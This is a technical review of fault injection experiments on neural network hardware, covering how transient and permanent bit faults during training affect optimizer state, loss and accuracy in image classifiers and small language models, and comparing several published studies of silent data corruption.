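Too many faults can make the network worse at its normal task. When Zahid and colleagues injected faults into all layers at once with a probability of 5%, fault-free accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 84.57% to 82.57%. Across Ma and Bloom's six tasks, the median increase in fault-free error was 0.3%, but the error rose by 11.8% in one of them, predicting when boiling becomes dangerous in a heated tube.

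In the low-voltage study, bit flips begin only after the training error has fallen below a set level, because flips from the start may prevent the network from learning. The spiking network learned despite having faults from the start, but it had far fewer of them and they never changed.

Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026), in *ESupNNet*, add that retraining large networks takes a lot of energy and that hardening a validated network means training and validating it again. They leave the original network unchanged and train a second, small network to recognise from the original's output scores when a fault has caused a wrong answer. The small network detected single errors with over 90% accuracy.

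### When a new fault appears in a deployed network

A network that performs well after retraining has weights adapted to particular faults. A fault that appears later finds no such preparation. The low-voltage study demonstrates this with a network trained on one fixed pattern of flipped bits, covering 2.5% of all bits:

| Bits flipped in the test | Test error |
|---|---|
| The training pattern (2.5%) | 7.41% |
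| Part of the training pattern (1%) | 8.50% |
| Random bits (1%) | 12.09% |
| Random bits (2.5%) | 61.59% |

At the same error rate, the network performs excellently with the faults that were present during training but is almost useless with others. It does slightly worse when some of the original faults are absent, because its weights still compensate for them. A similar problem could arise if someone copies the retrained weights to an undamaged chip, or if the fault is intermittent.

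The speech network of Zhang and colleagues tolerated far more faults with repair than without it. Once the faulty elements had been located and bypassed and the network retrained, it performed almost normally on a chip with some 32,000 of them. Without any repair, four faulty elements lowered its accuracy by 34 points. An element that wears out after the chip enters service can do similar damage until someone finds the fault and updates the bypass.

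To estimate that risk, the experimenter has to inject new faults into the retrained network, leaving the known faults and the bypass in place. Results from before retraining can't replace this test, because retraining changes all the weights and may leave the network with less spare capacity to absorb another fault.

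## What does a transient fault during training do?

During inference, a wrong value in a computing circuit usually spoils one result and then disappears. During training, a fault that lasts one clock cycle can still have an effect thousands of steps later, because each step changes the weights and all later steps start from the changed weights. But later steps can also repair the damage, since training keeps reducing the network's errors whatever caused them.

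### One wrong value in one training step

A training step processes a small batch of examples. Suppose a particle strike corrupts one product in a middle layer. The error can spread as follows:

1. In the forward pass, the wrong product changes a neuron output, which changes outputs in later layers.
2. The program computes the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the correct answers. The error may raise it.
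3. In the backward pass, the program works back through the layers and computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. This calculation reuses the neuron outputs, so wrong outputs give wrong gradients.
4. The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, combines the gradient with a running record of earlier gradients.
5. The optimizer changes the weights.

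If the fault strikes in the backward pass instead, it corrupts the gradient without affecting the loss of that step.

By the next step, the chip has overwritten the wrong product, the neuron outputs and the gradient. The weights, the optimizer's record and the moving variance remain. The moving variance is a running average that some normalisation layers keep of how widely their inputs vary.

The optimizer's record can hold an error for much longer than one might expect. Adam, a very common optimizer, updates each weight w from its gradient g by

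m ← β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²

w ← w − η · m / √v

where m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square and η is the learning rate. (The formulas leave out a correction for the first steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) Typical values are 0.9 for β₁ and 0.999 for β₂.

Suppose a fault changes one gradient from 0.01 to 10^10. Then m jumps to 10^9 and √v to about 3.2 × 10^8, so the weight moves by only about 3.2η, compared with at most roughly η in an ordinary update. But m shrinks by only 10% per step, so the weight keeps moving in the same wrong direction, by about 32η in total, until m has faded. √v shrinks by only 0.05% per step, so after m is back to normal, the optimizer still divides it by a huge number and the weight hardly moves. √v takes about 48,000 steps to return to 0.01.

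One frozen weight among millions does no harm, because the others can compensate. They may be unable to if the fault has corrupted the gradients of a whole layer. Recovery is easier if the fault has changed the weights but left the optimizer's state close to normal. Training then computes the next gradient from the changed weights and can reduce the loss from there, though the network may end up with different weights than it would have had without the fault.

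Many training programs also use gradient clipping, which scales down the whole gradient if its size exceeds a limit. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits in the inputs of a GPU's matrix multiplications while training a 60-million-parameter LLaMA-type language model. When they injected one harmful kind of gradient fault in about every tenth step without clipping, v became infinite and training stalled. With clipping, the same faults caused repeated bumps in the loss, but training continued.

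However, clipping scales down every gradient, so one enormous gradient reduces the correct ones to almost nothing. If the overall size of the gradients overflows to infinity, the scaling factor becomes zero. The batch then contributes nothing, and the optimizer moves the weights using only its record of earlier steps.

A fault confined to a single step did no measurable harm in this setting. Altenbernd and colleagues injected one at step 500, and the loss at step 1,000 was 4.30 ± 0.005 over ten random seeds, compared with 4.30 ± 0.006 without faults.

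### Nearly three million faults

Yi He's doctoral thesis, *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (2023), reports more than 2.9 million training runs with one transient fault each. The networks were several image classifiers (including four versions of ResNet18), the object detector Yolov3, a translation model and a maze-navigation network. Fault-free training took between 430 and 50,000 steps on eight devices.

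The hardware model was NVDLA, an open-source NVIDIA accelerator, adapted for training. For each run, a program picked a random flip-flop, which stores one bit inside the chip, and a random moment in training. It worked out which outputs of the current layer would be corrupted by flipping that bit, injected those errors in software and continued training. The run ended when an error message appeared or after twice the normal number of steps.

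The method covers control signals as well as data. A flipped control bit might set all 16 values computed in one cycle to zero or write them to the wrong memory addresses. The research team checked these fault models against 40,000 circuit-level simulations. About 11,000 of the simulated faults had an effect, and the software versions reproduced their wrong outputs.

Depending on the network, 82.3% to 90.3% of faults had no significant effect on final accuracy. Most runs with these faults finished slightly above the fault-free accuracy. The thesis suggests that the faults may have acted as useful noise, which can stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely. But if the fault-free figure came from a single run that finished slightly below average, most faulty runs would have finished above it by chance.

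The other 9.7% to 17.7% of faults caused clear failures. Some immediately produced infinite or "not a number" values, which are easy to notice. Others caused what the thesis calls latent outcomes, in which training continues without an error message but goes wrong:

| Outcome | Effect on accuracy | When it occurs | What stays wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowDegrade | Training accuracy falls over 10 to 100 steps, then stays low | Fault in the backward pass | Optimizer's record |
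| SharpSlowDegrade | The same, plus a sharp drop at the step of the fault | Fault in the forward pass of a network without normalisation layers | Optimizer's record |
| SharpDegrade | Training and test accuracy drop sharply and stay low | Optimizer that doesn't divide by past gradients | Weights and moving variance |
| LowTestAccuracy | Training accuracy looks normal, but test accuracy drops | Fault in the forward pass | Moving variance |

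SlowDegrade fits the Adam example above, where the weight drifts for a few dozen steps and then freezes. The thesis estimates that recovery could take between 10,000 and 100 million steps. Of the runs that went wrong because of the optimizer's record, only the translation model's recovered within twice the normal training time. Engineers later found SlowDegrade in real data centres.

LowTestAccuracy appeared in a ResNet whose moving variance kept 99% of its old value at each step instead of 90%. A moving variance of 10^37 would take about 800 steps to return to an ordinary size at 90% and about 8,500 at 99%, but the experiment followed this network for only 3,920 steps.

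Faults in certain control flip-flops, which make up 9.8% of all flip-flops, caused 55.7% to 68.5% of the failures. Faults in the flip-flops that hold the top two exponent bits of data values caused another 31.9% to 44.3%. A campaign that only flips bits in stored numbers would miss the control faults. The study's own method also leaves out faults that make the accelerator hang or run too slowly, which appeared only in the circuit-level simulations.

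### An early sign of later damage

In every latent case, an extremely large value appeared in either the optimizer's record or the moving variance within two steps of the fault. The values in the optimizer's record ranged from 2.7 × 10^8 to 1.2 × 10^19. By the thesis's calculation, which assumes normally distributed gradients, these values should almost never exceed a limit of 21 to 85, depending on the network, when there is no fault. The smallest harmful value in the moving variance was 6.5 × 10^16.

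A training program can therefore check these values after each step and repeat the last two steps if one is too large. The check slowed training by at most 0.025%. In a fault-injection campaign, an experimenter interested only in these four outcomes could also use the check to save time, by stopping a run after two steps if all the values were normal. Runs with an extreme value would have to continue, since some of them recover.

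Watching the loss is not a reliable way to detect these faults. Faults in the forward pass often made the loss jump, but with faults in the backward pass the loss looked normal throughout training, even when accuracy later suffered.

The thesis also compares its results with earlier studies of inference:

| Property | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation layers | Reduce the effect of faults | Can reduce or increase it |
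| Faults in early layers | More likely to cause visible errors | More harmful only for SlowDegrade |
| Some feature maps or inputs more vulnerable than others | Yes | No such pattern found |
| Infinite or "not a number" values | Not observed | A major type of failure |

The inference column is too general. Salami and colleagues found that transient faults in an accelerator's registers did more harm in late layers, and Qutub and colleagues needed a separate measure for images in which infinite values appeared. But the first row does show a real difference. A normalisation layer can bring a huge value back to a normal size during both inference and training, but during training it may also store that value in its moving variance and pass the error on to later steps.

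### Two fault-free runs can also differ

Even a tiny change early in training can produce a noticeably different network. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained an image classifier twice, changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the number format allows. The two accuracies were 41.27% and 30.85% after three epochs, and 90.12% and 90.0% at the end of training. Over 100 runs, such changes caused about as much variation in final accuracy as choosing all new starting weights, which gave a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points.

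Such a change also affects individual predictions. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), multiplying one random weight by 1.001 early in training changed many of the trained network's predictions. A flip in a low mantissa bit could do the same without making the network less accurate. Counting every changed prediction as a corruption, which is reasonable for inference, would classify that flip as very damaging.

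Experiments on training therefore need two kinds of fault-free run. A run with the same random seed and the same order of calculations shows whether the fault caused a deviation. Several runs with ordinary variation show whether the deviation is large enough to count as damage. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) used both to study defective machines from a cloud provider. Fine-tuning a language model on a healthy machine with the training examples in a different order changed 6.7% of its answers to a set of reading questions. On all but one of the 15 defective machines, fine-tuning changed fewer answers than that.

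Xia and colleagues divide a fault's effect by the largest difference between any two fault-free runs. That difference depends on the number of fault-free runs, which they don't report. If the results are normally distributed, the largest difference among ten runs is on average 2.7 times the difference between two, so the same fault would look 2.7 times as harmful with two fault-free runs as with ten.

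Two fault-free runs would also produce many false alarms. If a fault is harmless and the faulty run varies just as the fault-free ones do, then about a quarter of the time its final loss will exceed the reference run's by more than the difference between the two fault-free runs. With ten fault-free runs, this would happen in well under 10% of cases.

### Peak damage and final damage

Xia and colleagues used this measure to find which parts of a language model are most sensitive to faults during training. They trained two small models, SmolLM2-135M and NanoChat-GPT-124M, and injected faults in 1% of the steps over a period of about 800 steps for the first model and 950 for the second. Each run therefore had only about eight to ten faulty steps. In each of these steps, they chose 100,000 values at one place in one layer and flipped four random bits in every value.

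The damage was measured as peak deviation, the largest amount by which the loss exceeded that of the fault-free run at any step after the first fault, and final deviation, the excess at the last step. Each is compared with the normal variation between fault-free runs, which is larger at its peak than at the last step. For SmolLM2, the largest differences between fault-free runs were 0.0093 at any one step and 0.00046 at the last step. An excess of 0.001 is therefore more than twice the normal variation for a final deviation, but well within it for a peak.

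The two measures ranked the fault sites almost in reverse order, mainly because of how attention works. In attention, each token has a query, a key and a value. The model compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens, converts the results into shares that add up to 1, and uses these shares to average the values. A wrong query or key can only change the shares, so the output is still an average of correct values. A wrong value enters the average directly, so a huge value makes the output huge too.

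Faults in queries and keys had little immediate effect on the loss but left the largest final deviations. Faults in the values, in the rest of the block and at its output had large immediate effects, which mostly faded in later training steps. Faults at the normalisation steps had large immediate effects and also left large final deviations.

Xia and colleagues suggest that wrong attention shares silently shift training onto a different path. They didn't test this explanation separately, and it isn't obvious why a wrong share should have a longer-lasting effect than a wrong value. But the pattern held when they changed the layer, when they reduced the rate to 0.1% of steps (about one faulty step per run), and when they corrupted 1% of the values at each site instead of a fixed 100,000. The last check matters because 100,000 values are a larger share of a small set than of a large one. They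 ran all three checks only on SmolLM2.

The damage from query and key faults may still be too small to matter in practice. When Altenbernd and colleagues changed only the random seed, the final loss shifted by about 0.006, more than ten times the yardstick of 0.00046, so a fault can clearly exceed the yardstick and still matter less than the choice of seed. They also saw attention scores of up to 3 × 10^20 after faults in the forward pass, but almost all the faults that measurably raised their final loss were in the backward pass. This comparison is only rough because the models and training lengths differ.

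### Why the location of a gradient fault matters less

Xia and colleagues found similarly large deviations at most sites when the faults were in the gradients. They attribute this to the gradients' small size. Small numbers tend to have more zeros in their exponent bits, and flipping one of those zeros makes the number larger. A gradient of 2^(−20), for example, has the exponent field 01101011. Flipping bit 4, which is 0, multiplies the gradient by 65,536.

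This suggests a simple protection. The program multiplies the loss by 2^15 before the backward pass, which scales all the gradients by the same factor, and divides the gradients by 2^15 before updating the weights. This scaling changes the example gradient's exponent field to 01111010. Bit 4 is then 1, so the same flip makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller, and the weight misses most of one update.

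Xia and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2-1B with a fault in nearly every step, about half of them in the forward pass. Each fault corrupted ten values. Here are the final deviations:

| Protection | Final deviation in loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0172 |
| Recomputing queries and keys | 0.0169 |
| Monitoring the size of block outputs | 0.0144 |
| Scaling the gradients | 0.0003 |

Scaling the gradients removed about 98% of the damage, which is good evidence that small gradients were the main weakness. Recomputing queries and keys helped very little, even though faults there had left the largest final deviations in the forward-pass experiment. That experiment compared fault locations only within the forward pass, so it couldn't show how much those faults matter relative to gradient faults. With 100,000 corrupted values per fault, training with scaling alone produced infinite values. Each of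 the other two protections alone left a final deviation of about 0.09, and all three together reduced it to 0.0006.

### When to inject the fault and when to stop

The step at which a fault strikes affects both how far the network can diverge and how much time it has to recover. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied divergence in *The Butterfly Effect*, using a method that would also suit fault injection. They trained a network up to a chosen step, made two copies, slightly changed the weights of one and trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions. The effect shrank quickly when they made the change later.

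Summers and Dinneen found a slower decline. When they trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and only then allowed random variation, the final accuracies varied almost as much as when they allowed it from the start. But their random variation continued to the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues made only one change, which is closer to a transient fault.

A late fault causes less divergence but leaves less time to recover. In the thesis experiments, most of the faults that slightly reduced final accuracy without causing a clear failure struck late in training. The drop in accuracy was usually within 2% but could reach 6%, and training for 17% longer reduced it to less than 0.5%. Ma and colleagues saw a more extreme case on one defective machine, where a sudden rise in the loss near the end of fine-tuning left the model with zero accuracy. Models recovered from similar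 rises in the middle of training.

An experimenter can estimate the average risk over a whole training run by injecting faults at randomly chosen steps, as in the thesis. Injecting them at several fixed steps shows how the risk changes during training. Most of Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments covered only the first 1,000 steps, while the learning rate was still rising to its maximum, so those results may not apply to later stages.

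How long to follow a run after a fault depends partly on the optimizer. An error in v takes 693 steps to halve when β₂ is 0.999, and about 6,900 when it is 0.9999. Frozen weights therefore have little chance to recover in an experiment that stops 500 steps after the fault. The evaluation on Llama 3.2-1B used a β₂ of 0.95, which halves an error in about 14 steps, so a model trained with the more common 0.999 could recover more slowly.

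The choice of outcome measure matters just as much. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent faults, notes that earlier work on transient faults typically flips one bit and watches whether training recovers or crashes. Recording only these two outcomes would miss a small lasting loss of quality. Reporting peak and final deviation separately shows whether the damage faded, and the number of steps by which a fault sets training back makes the damage easier to understand. Altenbernd and colleagues compared the final loss of faulty runs with the loss at earlier stages of fault-free runs, and found that each fault had set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. Those faults lasted one to five steps and targeted the most sensitive calculations, so an average transient fault would set training back less.

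### From small experiments to large training runs

Most of these results come from networks far smaller than today's leading language models. The thesis argues that size doesn't change how errors spread, because the formulas for the optimizer and the normalisation layers are the same. That argument is convincing for the mechanisms but not for the percentages, which varied considerably even among the networks tested.

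Large training runs also use many more devices, which average their gradients after each step. Averaging over 1,000 devices makes an error in one device's gradient 1,000 times smaller. That would make a moderate error harmless, but it would only reduce an error of 10^19 to 10^16. If the faulty gradient is infinite, the average is infinite too, and every device's work for that step is lost.

Experimental fault rates are even further from normal operation. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training to silent data corruption. Assuming ten-second steps, that is one incident in about 78,000 steps, compared with one faulty step in 100 in the SmolLM2 experiments. There may have been other, unnoticed faults, but probably too few to account for the difference. Altenbernd and colleagues describe their fault rates as stress tests. The thesis design is more realistic for estimating the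 effect of a rare transient fault, because each run has only one fault and the rest of training to recover from it.

The errors may also be less extreme in practice. Ma and colleagues found that the gradient error on the defective machines never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's overall size, whereas the harmful faults in the thesis left values above 10^8 in the optimizer's record. However, Ma and colleagues studied only 15 machines, all with lasting defects. A single particle strike on a top exponent bit could still produce a much larger error.

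## What happens when the hardware stays faulty during training?

A defective circuit can keep corrupting training steps until someone takes the chip out of service, so the network may not recover from one error before the next occurs. After a particle strike, by contrast, the rest of the run is free of faults, so the network has time to recover.

The errors can also add up, because a defect may push values in the same direction every time. A sign bit stuck at 1 makes every number negative, whereas random flips of that bit change numbers in both directions. As a simplification, suppose that the program updates a weight by w ← w − η · g and that a fault adds the same error e to the gradient g in every step. After T steps, the errors alone have moved the weight by η · e · T. If their sign varied at random, they would typically move it by about η · e · √T, which is 100 times less after 10,000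 steps. The true gradient counteracts this drift, but the weight settles where the true gradient is −e instead of zero, and more training doesn't correct this while the fault lasts.

A permanent defect doesn't cause an error in every calculation, because a stuck bit causes no error when the correct value is the same. Other defects slow a signal down, so that it arrives too late only at certain voltages, temperatures or clock speeds. Both kinds cause intermittent errors during training.

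### Stuck bits in every layer

The thesis by He on accelerators also includes a study of permanent faults, done with Yanjing Li. It covers 102,800 training runs of ResNet18, Yolov3 and a translation model, each with one stuck-at fault that began at a random step and lasted until the end of training. The hardware was again NVDLA, which reads 64 values of each operand and computes 16 outputs per cycle. A stuck wire therefore corrupts the same bit in one of every 64 inputs, one of every 64 weights or one of every 16 outputs, in every layer and in both the forward and backward passes.

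He and Li injected these errors in software, because simulating the circuit for all the runs would have taken about 5,000 years. They checked the method against 25,000 circuit-level simulations. The method covers only the 14.41% of wires in the design that carry a number the software also handles.

Between 93.3% and 95.2% of the faults had no significant effect on final accuracy. The rest produced infinite or "not a number" (NaN) values in the step where the fault first acted, or a sharp drop in training accuracy within two steps. The outcome depended mainly on the bit:

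| Stuck bit | Effect |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit at 1 | Infinite or NaN values at once |
| Second exponent bit at 1, in inputs or outputs | Infinite or NaN values at once |
| Second exponent bit at 1, in weights | No immediate infinite or NaN values |
| Top exponent bit at 0 | Values of 2 or more shrink almost to zero, which can make accuracy collapse |

The second exponent bit is worth 64. If the top bit is 0, forcing the second bit to 1 gives an exponent field of at most 127, so the number's magnitude stays below 2. If the top bit is 1, the field is at least 192 and the magnitude is at least 2^65. Weights are rarely as large as 2, so their top bit is nearly always 0, while inputs and outputs reach that size more often. Exponent bits accounted for 75.6% of the stuck-at-1 faults that made accuracy collapse, mantissa bits for 14.3% and the sign bit for 10.1%.

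Clear failures resulted from 4.8% to 6.7% of permanent faults, compared with 9.7% to 17.7% of transient faults in the same thesis. The transient rate is higher partly because the transient study included control circuits, which caused more than half of its failures. Without them, a rough calculation from the published ranges gives a failure rate of 3% to 9% for transient faults. The permanent rate is also lower because some stuck bits happen to match the data.

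The results also depend on the definition of "significant". The thesis counts runs as unaffected if accuracy fell by less than 2%, which happened in 27.7% to 41.1% of all runs.

### From an H100's circuits to a language model

*LLM-PRISM*, by researchers at the University of Rochester, NVIDIA and Duke University, describes a similar study of language models on NVIDIA's H100, a GPU widely used for training. The method has four steps:

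1. Record calculations from a training run and replay them in a simulation of the H100's circuit description. The simulation covers the arithmetic units, tensor cores, registers and caches.
2. Insert one stuck-at fault at a time, with more faults in units that occupy more of the chip. Record the "error signature" of each fault, meaning which bits of the output are wrong, by how much and in what pattern.
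3. Keep only the signatures of faults that get past the chip's own error detection.
4. Train a language model on real H100s and corrupt its numbers in software according to these signatures.

The researchers collected over 6,000 signatures, and many do not resemble a single random bit flip. A fault in a tensor core corrupted 3 × 3 patches of a matrix, always in the same bit. A stuck output bit in an arithmetic unit left most results correct but occasionally produced a huge error. A fault in a cache line corrupted a whole row.

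For each training run, the experimenter chooses which GPU is faulty, the step at which the fault begins and the fault rate, which is the probability that the defect causes an error in a given step. A rate of 1 represents a stuck-at fault, which acts in every step, and a low rate represents an intermittent fault. Each time the defect acts, the tool randomly selects a new layer, position within the layer and bit pattern. It also selects whether to corrupt the outputs of the forward pass, the gradients passed back between layers or the gradients of the weights.

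The injected faults are less repetitive than a real defect. A broken tensor core would process parts of many layers in each step, but the tool, as the paper describes it, corrupts only one place per step, even at a rate of 1. It also draws a new bit pattern each time, which makes the errors less likely to have a consistent direction. The experiments may therefore understate the effect of a fault that is always active.

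The researchers carried out 7,664 complete training runs of two GPT-2 models, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, on 16 GPUs. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which was 28.54 without faults. Fault-free runs varied by up to 1%, so they counted a run as changed only if its perplexity differed by more than 1%.

They found four patterns of damage:

- **Spike and recover.** An occasional NaN value appears in the loss. The program skips that update and halves the factor by which it scales the loss, and training returns to normal.
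- **Spike and degrade.** NaN values appear so often that the program skips many updates and the scaling factor collapses.
- **Silent degradation.** No NaN values appear, but the loss settles above its fault-free level.
- **Gradual drift.** The loss looks normal while the weights move away from those of the fault-free run.

The paper claims that only the first pattern would appear with transient faults. Experiments by He contradict this, since a single transient fault could leave accuracy low for the rest of training without an error message.

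### How often and for how long

Fault rates of 0.1% to 1% of steps made no measurable difference to perplexity in these runs, but rates of 5% and above did damage. Even at a rate of 100%, the median perplexity in the FP16 number format was 28.58, almost exactly normal, but the worst 5% of runs had perplexities of 192.4 or more. A campaign with only a few runs at each setting could easily miss these bad runs.

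Altenbernd and colleagues measured the effect of frequency more directly by repeating the same fault at different rates. Their tool adds code around a chosen matrix-multiplication instruction on a real GPU. This code flips a bit in an input register before the instruction runs and restores the register afterwards, so the stored data remain correct and only the result is wrong. The experimenter chooses the multiprocessor, the thread, the calculation and the bit, and the training script switches the fault on and off.

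The table shows the loss of a 60-million-parameter model after 1,000 steps, over ten random seeds, with a harmful exponent-bit fault in the backward pass:

| Share of steps with a fault | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 ± 0.006 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 ± 0.003 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 ± 0.018 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 ± 0.046 |
| Every step | 7.38 ± 0.073 |

With a fault in every step, the perplexity is about 22 times its normal value. With a fault in 1 of every 100 steps, it is about 3% above normal. That would count as a change by the standard used in *LLM-PRISM*, but that study found no effect at the same rate. The results probably differ because Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately used one of the most harmful combinations of calculation and bit, while the GPT-2 runs used a mixture.

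Consecutive faulty steps may do more harm than scattered ones. The final loss was 4.35 when the fault began at step 500 and lasted nine steps, and 4.33 when faults were scattered at a rate of 1 in 100, which gives about ten faulty steps. This comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments also differ in when the faults struck, but it is a good reason to report the length of each burst as well as the overall rate.

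Longer runs gave lasting damage at larger sizes too. Altenbernd and colleagues trained three models for 10,000 steps, with a fault about once every 100 steps that lasted one to five steps:

| Parameters | Loss without faults | Loss with faults |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 |

The faulty runs ended at a loss that the fault-free runs had reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, though the researchers meant these fault rates as stress tests.

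All three models returned to their fault-free loss when the researchers repeated a step whenever the weight updates suddenly changed in size. However, the researchers switched the fault off during the repeat, which favours the repair, because on a chip with a permanent fault the repeated step could go wrong again. They expect the GPU to assign the work differently the second time, but accept that a device with frequent faults needs replacing. The repair by He and Li moves the training to a healthy device before repeating the last two steps.

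### Does an early fault do more harm?

In the GPT-2 experiments, faults that began at step 2,571 did more damage than faults that began at step 5,142 or 7,713. The researchers attribute this to the model's greater sensitivity early in training. But each fault stayed active until training ended, so earlier faults also corrupted more steps. If training lasted about 10,300 steps, which would put the starting points one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through, the earliest fault was active for about three times as long as the latest.

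An experimenter could separate the two explanations by keeping the fault active for the same number of steps from each starting point. Runs with earlier faults would then have more training left afterward, so each run would also need the same number of fault-free steps between the end of the fault and the final measurement.

### The safest number format depends on the measure

*LLM-PRISM* ranks the 8-bit format FP8 as the most resilient, followed by bfloat16 and then FP16, based on how widely perplexity varied among the runs. Crash rates give the opposite order. These are the results for the smaller GPT-2 model:

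| Format | Perplexity unchanged | Perplexity changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| Bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

A crashed run has no valid perplexity, so it can't widen the spread in perplexity. FP8 looks good by that measure partly because the measure excludes its worst runs. An engineer who worries about a bad model going unnoticed might still prefer FP8, since a crash is visible, but one who wants training to finish would prefer FP16.

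The paper attributes the crashes to the narrower range of low-precision formats, in which large errors soon overflow. That could explain the result for FP8 but not for bfloat16, whose range is much wider than FP16's. The size of the errors may be a better explanation. Flipping the top exponent bit changes an ordinary value by a factor of 2^128 in bfloat16 but only 2^16 in FP16, so an error in FP16 is more likely to damage the model without crashing it.

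The overall percentages also depend on the mixture of fault rates. The researchers ran separate campaigns at each rate, although they expect most real defects to act rarely. If so, the percentages overstate the harm a randomly chosen defect would do.

### Forward pass or backward pass?

The two language-model studies differ on where faults matter. In the GPT-2 runs, errors in the forward pass and in the gradients passed back between layers caused the most crashes, about 60% at comparable fault rates. Errors in the weight gradients did little. Altenbernd and colleagues found almost no lasting harm from faults in the forward pass, but in their backward-pass experiments the size of the gradient jumped from its normal value of about 2 to between 100 and 10^19, and sometimes to infinity.

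The findings for the backward pass may be compatible, because Altenbernd and colleagues did not report the two kinds of gradient separately. They also trained on a single GPU, whereas *LLM-PRISM* attributes the mild effect of weight-gradient errors to the optimizer's running average and to the averaging of weight gradients across its 16 GPUs.

Averaging can't be the whole reason, though, because an error in the forward pass also reaches the weights only through gradients that the GPUs average. A forward-pass error probably does more damage because it travels through all the later layers and corrupts many gradients, while an error in a weight gradient stays where it is. The results for the forward pass still conflict, perhaps because the experiments corrupted different numbers of values. Altenbernd and colleagues changed one bit in one thread's input, whereas a signature from the H100 can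 cover a whole row.

### Fifteen defective machines

Injected faults are only as realistic as the experimenter's assumptions about them. Ma and colleagues instead trained models on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each one with a healthy machine running the same training. The compiler fixed the order of all calculations, so any difference between the two machines' results came from the defect. They could not choose where or when an error occurred, but they could stop it from spreading by copying correct values from the healthy machine to the defective one.

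When they did this after each half of every block (attention and the feed-forward part), 12 of the 15 machines made errors. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the attention outputs in the forward pass were wrong. On all but two, no more than about one value in 6,000 was wrong in any part of the calculation. Errors often came in bursts separated by long error-free periods, unlike the constant error probability per step in the GPT-2 experiments.

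Some of the wrong values were off by very large factors, on one machine by almost 10^13, but a relative error can be that large simply because the correct value is close to zero. When the researchers instead copied the correct weights after each training step, one machine's gradients were wrong in every step, so a fault rate of 1 does occur in practice. The gradient errors on these machines stayed within about 5%, so the injection experiments are extreme mainly in the size of their errors.

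In a third experiment, Ma and colleagues let errors accumulate while training an 8-billion-parameter model for 2,500 steps. The loss was almost identical on all the machines, but the weights on the faulty ones drifted steadily away from those on the healthy ones. The drift was similarly fast on most of the faulty machines, even though some made errors millions of times more often than others. One machine made no errors for 450 steps and then diverged quickly. The researchers conclude that the errors only start the divergence, and that the training task largely determines its speed.

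The growing weight differences in *LLM-PRISM* are therefore weak evidence of damage, since a harmless change can have the same effect. Two language tests in the paper provide better evidence, because some models with nearly normal perplexity scored below the fault-free model on them. But the paper doesn't report how much the scores of fault-free models vary. When Ma and colleagues changed only the order of the training examples on a healthy machine, accuracy on one set of questions rose from 83.8% to 86.3%.

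Their own fine-tuning comparison has a similar weakness. It covered a 7-billion-parameter model and six question sets, and compared the effect of each faulty machine with the effect of changing the order of the examples. On ScienceQA, the models trained on six of the 15 faulty machines differed from the healthy machine's model on more answers than the reordered run did, up to 21.5% compared with 14.6%. This could easily be chance, because only one alternative order was tested. Those six models were also more accurate than the healthy machine's. The clear failures came from one machine, which left the model with zero accuracy on two question sets. The models from two other machines gave exactly the same answers as the healthy machine's on all six sets.

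### Control against realism

| Study | What the experimenter controls | Realism | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Li | Wire, bit and starting step | Errors checked against circuit simulations, but no control circuits | 102,800 runs, three networks |
| *LLM-PRISM* | GPU, starting step and fault rate | Error patterns from H100 circuits, but assumed fault rates | 7,664 runs, up to 355 million parameters |
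| Altenbernd and colleagues | Instruction, thread, bit, rate and duration | Real GPU, but artificial flips in matrix multiplications only | Up to 1.3 billion parameters |
| Ma and colleagues | Machine, model and training data | Real defects | 15 machines, up to 8 billion parameters |

In all four studies, most of the faults or machines tested left the model close to normal, and a small number did severe damage. In the three injection studies, exponent bits or very large values caused most of the harm. Their failure percentages aren't comparable because the studies used different sets of faults and different thresholds for damage.

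Tests on the real machines leave some doubt about which circuits to target. Ma and colleagues added a checksum to the matrix multiplications, but it detected errors frequently on only one of the 15 machines. The errors may have been too small for the checksum to detect, or the defects may lie mostly outside the circuits that multiply matrices, in which case the instruction-level experiments target the wrong part of the chip.

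The checksum may also have made the errors rarer, because it slowed the machines down and some defects appear only under heavy load. One machine whose gradients were wrong in every step made hardly any errors when the researchers compared values after each half of a block. An experimenter could record errors on defective machines and replay them in software, to combine real faults with control over place and time. But the machine would have to stay almost as busy during recording as in normal training, or many of the errors would not occur.

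## What changes when several faults are injected at once?

Most studies of inference inject one fault per round. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, call this the single-fault assumption. They tested every stuck-at fault in the weights of two image classifiers, one at a time, which came to 17,174,144 faults in ResNet-20 and 141,029,376 in MobileNetV2. One advantage of the assumption is that it limits the number of experiments. ResNet-20 has 268,346 weights of 32 bits, or about 8.6 million bits, so there are 8.6 million possible single flips but about 37 trillion possible pairs. Even the single faults took 37 days to test.

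The single-fault assumption is also realistic where faults are rare. If an average of 0.01 faults hit the weights between reloads, about 1% of the periods between reloads contain a fault, and only about 0.5% of those contain more than one. But this calculation treats every flip as a separate event, and it fails if one particle flips several bits or if faults arrive faster than the system clears them.

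### Four reasons for injecting more than one

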